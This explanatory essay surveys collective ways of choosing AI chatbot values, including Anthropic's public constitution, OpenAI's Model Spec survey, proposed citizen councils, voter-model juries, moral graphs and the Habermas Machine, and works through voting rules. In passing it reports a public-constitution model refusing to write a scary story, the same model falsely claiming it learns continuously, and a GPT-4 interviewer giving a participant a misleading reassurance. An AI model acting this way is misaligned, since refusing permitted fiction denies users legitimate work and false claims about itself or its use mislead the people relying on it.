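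Leaving out a divisive principle can be right, because one group might want a rule that would harm the other. But the chatbot still has to answer the questions that the principle would have covered, and its answers then depend on the rest of its training, which the company controls. The filter therefore lets either group keep a principle out of the constitution, but neither can get one in alone. Suppose 95% of one group and 30% of the other want principle X, and the figures for principle Y are the reverse. Each scores 0.285 and fails, even if both groups would gladly accept X and Y together, because deciding on each principle separately prevents a deal, as in Jenny's problem. Huang and colleagues mention that they could have kept every statement and used the higher-scoring ones more often in training. That would give some influence to divisive principles, but also to harmful ones.

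### What changed in the chatbot

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitution.

| | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

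The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose between their answers. A 22-point lead means raters would pick the model with Anthropic's constitution as less harmful about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant, while Anthropic's account, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference. The model with the public's constitution showed less stereotyping on all nine dimensions of a bias test, including disability, but Anthropic describes the improvement as small.

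The two models differed more in individual answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the other said it had no view. The public's model refused to write a very scary story about death, apparently because of the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." People who voted for a chatbot that isn't scary were probably not thinking of fiction. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model claimed that it learned continuously and grew smarter with more data, which Huang and colleagues link to a principle about learning from mistakes. The public had also asked for truthfulness, but nobody had decided which principle should take priority, so that was left to the model.

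Two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often such answers occur. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Both models also trained on the same prompts. Anthropic thinks this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. The raters were online workers rather than the people who had voted, so the experiment doesn't show whether the voters got the chatbot they wanted.

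### Ranking answers instead of rules

OpenAI's 2025 survey, which included the polygyny prompt, avoided some of this vagueness by asking people about specific answers. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings.

OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with people's instead of combining people's rankings in an election. The model's and people's rankings agreed about 80% of the time on average. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agreed with one another. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, and people split 80 to 20 on every pair, then 80% is the highest score any set of rules could achieve.

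The researchers then looked for changes to the Spec in two ways. In the first, a model studied the disagreements, suggested new wording, and kept wording that brought the Spec's rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked those changes against participants' written reasons. In one conversation, the researcher noticed indirect suicidal intent that the automated method missed.

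The automated method is itself an aggregation rule, and it favours majorities. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, wording that supports their choice gets 60% agreement and the opposite wording gets 40%. Unlike the consensus score, it doesn't check whether the other 40% form a distinct group.

OpenAI made the final decisions in an internal review. It separated clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle, and was less willing to change the Spec's higher-ranking rules. The largest disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The reviewers considered risks that a participant wouldn't see in a single conversation, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. OpenAI also says participants judged erotica without considering children's safety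 or emotional reliance. It adopted some changes, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible.

These are fair reasons for not simply following the rankings. But OpenAI didn't tell the participants about the objections, which might have changed their minds, or ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It acknowledges that so much automation may also weaken the legitimacy of the process.

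### Who decides in 2026

According to the companies, public votes on these documents have been advisory. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an evolving document and describes collective alignment as one of the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. Anthropic said in 2023 that its employees had curated the constitution then in use for Claude, and it trained only experimental models on the public's version. Frazier (2026) writes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or similar documents at other leading companies. This outsider's judgement doesn't rule out informal influence, but it is consistent with what the companies say about their experiments.

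As a remedy, Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. Its 100 randomly selected members would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test how models behave under each one. Companies could ignore the Council, but only models trained on one of its three constitutions would qualify for federal contracts.

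This would give the public more power than either company's experiment did, and choosing whole documents lets members accept a rule they dislike to get one they care about. Approving three constitutions can also leave room for disagreement, depending on the voting rule. If each member votes for three and the most popular win, 51 members who agree can choose all three. A proportional rule could guarantee any 26 members who agree one of the three. Random selection could still miss small minorities: a group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having nobody on a council of 100.

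The members would choose constitutions but not write them, so the results would depend heavily on who submits them. A company could also pick whichever of the three suited it best. Frazier offers the plan as a sketch and accepts that it may have fatal flaws.

### Juries that keep up with public opinion

Frazier's Council could revise its choices every two years. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a cheaper way to keep an AI system up to date with people's values. She imagines that researchers had built a powerful AI in 1956 and that everyone still used it with the values of that year. To avoid this, her method has three stages:

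1. Developers use many people's comparisons to fit a few shared scoring functions, along with weights that describe how much each person cares about each function.
2. For each request, the system generates several answers. A jury of these learned voter models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. Later, new people answer a small number of the original questions. Developers fit weights for them, leave the scoring functions unchanged, and add the new voter models to the pool of jurors.

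A person's score for answer *a* is Σₖ wₖ · vₖ(*a*), where each vₖ is a function shared by everyone and wₖ is that person's weight on it. Fitting a few weights takes little data, and Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons per person were enough.

She demonstrated the method on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The six scoring functions were care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. She set the typical weights for each century by hand, so the results tell us about voting rules and not about history. Juries of 30 chose among ten answers to each of three questions, and she repeated this with 200 random juries. On gender equality, these answers won most often:

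| Jury | Plurality | Instant run-off | Borda count | Copeland's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 20th century | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 21st century | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal numbers from each | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The mixed jury chose the 16th century's favourite under two rules and the 20th century's under the other two. The same happened on marriage. Across all three questions, juries from a single century chose the same answer under every rule in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so in only one of three. The choice of rule therefore mattered most when jurors disagreed. The selection of jurors also mattered, since the mixed jury's usual winner on gender equality won only 55% to 67% of the time.

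Freedman prefers instant run-off because near-duplicate answers don't change the winner, as they can in RLHF. Suppose 55 people prefer answer B and 45 prefer answer A. A′ is a slightly clumsier version of A that everyone ranks just below it. B′ is as good as B, so B's supporters split 28 to 27 between them.

| Answers on offer | Plurality | Borda count | Instant run-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | B |
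| A, A′ and B | B | **A** | B |
| A, B and B′ | **A** | B | B |

In the second row, adding A′ gives A an extra point on every ballot, so A beats B by 145 points to 110. In the third row, B and B′ split the majority's first-place votes. Instant run-off avoids both problems because it eliminates the duplicate and transfers its ballots to the original.

This is a good reason to prefer instant run-off when a model writes the options. Her results for the three centuries don't illustrate it, because she asked for answers that differed morally, but they do show a possible drawback. With the mixed jury, instant run-off chose the 16th century's answer on gender equality, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule chose the 20th century's, which may be closer to a compromise. With the 100 ballots on polygyny, instant run-off also eliminated the compromise first.

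Freedman also considers how long jurors should serve. If the jury includes everyone recruited in the last ω periods, and the population's values move by at most δ per period, older jurors make the jury's values differ from the population's current values by at most (ω − 1)δ/2, or 2δ for five periods. Using fewer periods lowers this error but leaves fewer jurors, who represent the population less accurately. Her calculation doesn't cover new moral concerns that no weighting of the original scoring functions can capture. If people develop such concerns, developers will have to repeat the expensive first stage.

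### Manipulating the public's values

A system that follows changes in public opinion will also follow changes that somebody has engineered. Baum sorts the ways of doing this by what they alter, and by whether they happen while designers build the system or after it is in use:

| | In the design | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Whose views count | Include only allies | Kill rivals |
| How to measure views | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
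| How to combine views | Gerrymander | |

In his most extreme example, one country builds a very powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive. Another invests in weapons and kills the first country's population, and the AI then follows the killers' values. A chatbot survey could not provoke anything close to this, but the example shows that a rule can reward people for changing who is left to vote. More ordinary ways to manipulate the result include disinformation and stopping people from voting. If AI systems ever had votes, somebody could win by copying them.

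In the procedures used so far, manipulation by the designers seems the more realistic danger. Baum points out that there are usually several defensible ways to set up a vote, so designers can pick whichever gives the result they want and defend it on principle. Anthropic and CIP had to decide which statements to remove, which to merge and where to put the cut-off. Nothing suggests that they abused these choices, which they published along with the data, but a company that wanted a particular constitution could have used the same choices to get it.

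Banning all influence on people's values would be a mistake, because education and honest argument change them too. Baum counts the campaign for women's suffrage as good manipulation, since it improved the rule about whose views count. He concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good manipulation from bad. They can't derive it from society's aggregate values, because those are what the manipulation changes. He offers the alternative of giving up on social choice and using another ethical framework.

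Some practical defences need only modest moral agreement. Designers can fix the moderation rules, the number of groups and the cut-off before anyone votes. They can recruit people at random instead of letting anyone join through a website, and publish the votes so that others can check whether a different cut-off would have changed the result. Anthropic and CIP did some of this, but chose the cut-off after the vote. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would write the Council's training materials, so critics of those experts should help write them too. With Freedman's juries, developers could investigate a sudden shift in new jurors' weights before letting those jurors vote. A slow propaganda campaign would get past all these checks, because the people it had persuaded would be reporting their views honestly.

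## Deliberation through a moral graph and AI-drafted group statements

The Americans who wrote and voted on rules for Anthropic's chatbot didn't discuss them with each other. In two other procedures, people explain or reconsider their views before those views are combined. In the first, a chatbot interviews each person about the value behind an opinion, and participants then judge which values are improvements on others. In the second, a language model drafts a statement for a small group and rewrites it after the members criticise it.

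### From an opinion to a value

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried the first procedure on 500 Americans in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). The sample matched the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three requests to ChatGPT: a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used, or a Christian girl considering an abortion and asking what she should do.

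GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things that someone attends to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. For example, when someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, checking that it's open is merely practical, but looking for a place that suits an intimate conversation reflects a value. GPT-4 wrote up the result as a "values card", with a title and a list of things to attend to, and 97% of participants ended up with one.

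One participant began with "Do what Jesus would want you to do", and added that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked about her own decisions. She recalled that in college she once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and said her faith had matured since. The chatbot then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers. The chatbot answered that the card was personal to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. She eventually agreed, but still "only with fellow Christians".

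That answer was misleading. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's report on this first, OpenAI-funded run, gives the designers' goal as one model that works for people of every party and culture. The card also omits what she most insisted on, that abortion is wrong and that other religions are false. It may describe how she makes decisions, but it's a poor record of how she wants ChatGPT to behave.

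### From values to a graph

The system merged cards that expressed the same value, which left 85. GPT-4 then looked for pairs in which one card might improve on the other. For each pair, it wrote a short story about someone who moves from the original value to the possible improvement in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character had become wiser. If most readers of a story said yes, the system drew an arrow from the first card to the second. The finished moral graph had 100 arrows.

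In the technical sense used here, one value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This is either because the first value clarifies what mattered about the second or because it balances the second against other concerns. On the homework request, participants thought a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser.

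Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages, to find the best-supported card for each context. A card scores higher when more arrows point to it and when those arrows come from high-scoring cards. Suppose three cards point to A, A points to D, and there are no other arrows. If every card starts with 1 point and passes on 85% of its score (a common setting), A gets 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55 and D gets 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02. D ranks above A, even though it has one arrow and A has three, on the assumption that people who would move to A would then move on to D.

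In the abortion case, "Religious Adherence" ended up in a religious branch of the graph, where "Faith-anchored personal growth" won. Under that card, ChatGPT should consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. A model that used the graph would match the conversation to a context, look up the winning card and write an answer that considers the items on the card's list. If the girl began to panic, the context would change and another card might apply.

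Klingefjord and colleagues think PageRank also helps identify expertise. Among participants who had considered or had an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this card rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes. The evidence covers only one card on one question, and someone who opposes abortion could deny that having or considering one makes a person a moral expert.

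The graph is still an aggregation rule, although they present it as an alternative to aggregating values, because a majority decides each arrow and PageRank combines the arrows. Each majority was also drawn from few judgements. Five hundred people read three stories each, which gives 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per arrow on average. Because a single arrow can put D ahead of A, a handful of readers may have decided some of the winners.

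### What the participants thought of it

Republicans and Democrats produced somewhat different cards, but the Institute found cases in which a Republican chose one value, a Democrat chose another, and both judged a third to be wiser than their own. These cases show that agreement across parties is possible, but they don't show how common it is. Disagreement about direction led the designers to drop only two of the 71 possible arrows that had enough votes to assess.

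About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their card was placed fairly in the graph. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis votes with 300 people each, one of them on the abortion request. The moral graph got higher ratings than Polis on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy.

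However, the designers ran this evaluation themselves, and Lowe worked at OpenAI for most of the project. Participants also rated a conversation rather than a chatbot trained on its results. The Institute expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

A sympathetic interviewer may have raised the ratings too. In the abortion interview, the chatbot opened most of its replies by thanking or affirming the participant. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared AI and human mediators who prepared people for a negotiation, and found that the AI's messages contained affirming content almost twice as often (36.6% against 18.9%). After talking to the AI, people rated the issues as slightly more important (by 0.20 points on average), while those who talked to a human rated them as less important (by 0.36). The researchers thought this much affirmation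 may entrench people's positions.

When participants chose which cards would be wise to apply to their request, they picked cards written for it 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other requests 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise to new situations, but this result is harder to interpret than they suggest. They also claim that the cards give precise guidance for particular contexts. If so, one would expect a card about abortion advice to fit a request for abortion advice better than a card about homework does.

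### Who decides what counts as wiser

The designers chose the definition of "wiser", drawing on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. GPT-4 then wrote the stories, under instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so readers saw only an argument for the change. One could easily write the opposite story, about a parent who relied on curiosity until she saw that her son also needed discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could influence the graph and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing half the readers the reverse story and checking whether most people approve of both, which would mean that the arrow reflects the writing rather than the values.

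The interview has a similar effect, because the designers treat "abortion is murder" as a slogan with a more widely shared value behind it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later account of the method, counts this filtering as a strength. Sometimes it is, since people repeat slogans they have hardly thought about. But "abortion is murder" can also be a considered moral belief, and then the filter produces agreement by removing what people disagree about.

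The best defence is that the question was how a chatbot should advise the girl, and people who disagree about whether abortion is wrong may well agree that ChatGPT should help her think it through. Still, this answer conflicts with the view that an adviser should discourage a grave wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts have no balancing value, and suggest separate models or a vote for those.

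### How the Habermas Machine works

The second procedure keeps people's stated opinions and looks for wording that a group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested it in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Groups usually had five members, who never talked to one another directly, and each question took about 15 minutes:

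1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from the opinions.
3. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the drafts.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this to produce several candidates.
5. The members rank the candidates themselves, and the Schulze method picks the one to discuss.
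6. Each member privately criticises it. The system writes revised statements, and the members rank those too.

The second model works as a learned voter model, but its errors matter less than in the food charity's system because it only chooses a shortlist, and the members themselves then vote.

### The Schulze method with three options

The Schulze method is a voting rule that can pick a winner even when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 100 people rank three drafts. Forty rank them X > Y > Z, 35 rank them Y > Z > X, and 25 rank them Z > X > Y. Then X beats Y by 65 to 35, Y beats Z by 75 to 25, and Z beats X by 60 to 40.

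The method looks for chains of victories from one draft to another, and a chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory.

| Pair | Strongest chain from the first to the second | Strongest chain back | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X beats Y: 65 | Y beats Z, Z beats X: 60 | X |
| X and Z | X beats Y, Y beats Z: 65 | Z beats X: 60 | X |
| Y and Z | Y beats Z: 75 | Z beats X, X beats Y: 60 | Y |

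X is ahead of both other drafts, so it wins. With three options, this is the same as ignoring the narrowest majority in the cycle. The Borda count would have chosen Y, with 110 points to X's 105 and Z's 85.

The Schulze method always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it picks C, the compromise, on the 100 ballots about polygyny. It also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, the same advantage that led Freedman to prefer instant run-off. Its weakness is that it follows majorities, so when three of the five members share a favourite, only the drafting and the criticism can protect the other two.

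### Preference over human mediators

The research involved 5,734 people. To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received some training and earned a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the comparison covered only first drafts, without the round of criticism. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters thought the AI's statements were clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's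 view, although the article's opening summary lists perceived fairness among the AI's advantages.

In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, members preferred the statement revised after their criticism to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer a revision just because they had worked on it, so another 50 groups compared revisions that used their criticisms with revisions that ignored them. They ranked the revisions that used their criticisms higher.

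### Division and minority opinion

Before and after the discussions, members rated their own position on each question. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a 4–1 split scores 60 and a 3–2 split scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. When one member switches sides, a five-person group's score changes by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first main experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

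In 75 other groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't change. But the mediator may not need to be an AI, because groups converged to a similar degree in the rounds where human mediators beat the AI.

Minorities influenced the wording of the group statements more than they influenced members' final positions. Tessler and colleagues used a text-analysis model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Yet members' positions moved towards the majority on average. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and minorities in 20% to 26%.

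These weights measure how close a statement's wording is to each side, not whether the minority could accept it. A statement halfway between two positions may be unacceptable to both sides. Asking members to mark statements they found unacceptable, as OpenAI did with chatbot answers, would have tested this directly.

People can also feel worse when an AI relays their views than when they speak for themselves. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. When an AI rephrased the junior's private views and posted them, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors discounted messages from a machine. Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made counterarguments of its own. Many real groups have this kind of hierarchy, though Tessler and colleagues' groups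 did not.

### Does discussion prevent extreme outcomes?

People voting between fixed options can't choose a compromise that isn't on the ballot. A drafter can add one, but that may not be enough for it to win. Suppose three of five people want a chatbot to refuse a request, two want it to answer in full, and someone proposes answering with a warning. If the three still prefer refusal, refusal wins. At least one of them has to change their mind for the compromise to win, so the case for deliberation depends on which way discussion moves people.

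Deliberation can move people's views the wrong way, because like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they discuss an issue together, which psychologists call group polarisation. Formal assemblies are meant to counter this with a varied membership, expert evidence and a moderator, but Tessler and colleagues report that research on them is mixed. Assemblies have brought opinions closer together in some cases and polarised them in others, and they have led to both better and worse decisions.

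Their own assembly had 200 members, whom they recruited to represent the British population. (*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in deliberation, wrongly describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample.) The members discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, without expert testimony. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
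|---|---|---|
| Reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinion on Brexit didn't change. The shifts don't all favour one political side, and the researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused them, so simple political bias in the model seems an unlikely explanation.

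None of this shows that discussion makes outcomes less extreme. The agreement score is the same whether a group unites behind a harsh policy or a mild one. Also, the groups without a mediator only read opinions, so their results don't show what would have happened in an open discussion. A better test would have groups vote on options that some members call intolerable and compare the winners before discussion, after open discussion and after mediated discussion.

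*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) comes somewhat closer, because it counts how often talks break down. Of the 55 disputes with an AI mediator, 47.3% ended without a deal, compared with 58.0% of the 50 with a human mediator. With so few disputes, this gap could easily be due to chance. The AI did significantly reduce the negative emotion in people's messages, which might help in a heated moral argument.

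### From policy statements to rules for an AI

The Habermas Machine wrote statements about British public policy, and nobody has used them to govern a chatbot. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), describes its output as material for further discussion, not binding policy. Neither this system nor the moral graph appears to have been independently replicated.

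To write rules for an AI this way, developers would have to ask about particular requests, so that groups couldn't settle on something as vague as "be fair". They would also need new training data, because the small model that predicted people's rankings may not predict views on chatbot behaviour as well. It did better than the much larger, general Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was trained on data from people doing this task. The follow-up suggests showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes, which would matter most for those who write in non-standard English. Developers would then have to train a model on the agreed statements and check that it follows them.

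Scale is a harder problem, since five people can't speak for millions of users. Simply feeding in thousands of opinions might produce short, bland statements. The follow-up proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, then among the ten groups. This makes each stage easy to inspect, but it can distort the result. If six out of ten were enough to carry every stage, 216 well-placed people could outvote the other 784. With random seating, a minority of 30% would have six or more seats at only about 5% of tables, and its view could disappear after the first round. The system's drafts give minorities some weight, which should reduce the distortion, but whether it would last through three rounds is untested.

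People would also have more reason to misreport their views. The system assumes that they are sincere, which is plausible in a paid study with nothing at stake. A member who wants a moderate rule could write an extreme opinion to pull the draft toward the rule she wants. The members' final rankings limit this, but the follow-up notes that regular users might learn to manipulate the system and calls for research on how to detect or discourage it.

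*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he didn't think discussion should be steered towards agreement. Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a clear account of what a group disagrees about. That is a good answer for a citizens' assembly, which can pass the disagreement on to a parliament. But a chatbot has to reply to the girl who asks about abortion, so its developers would still need a rule for the points that still divide the group.
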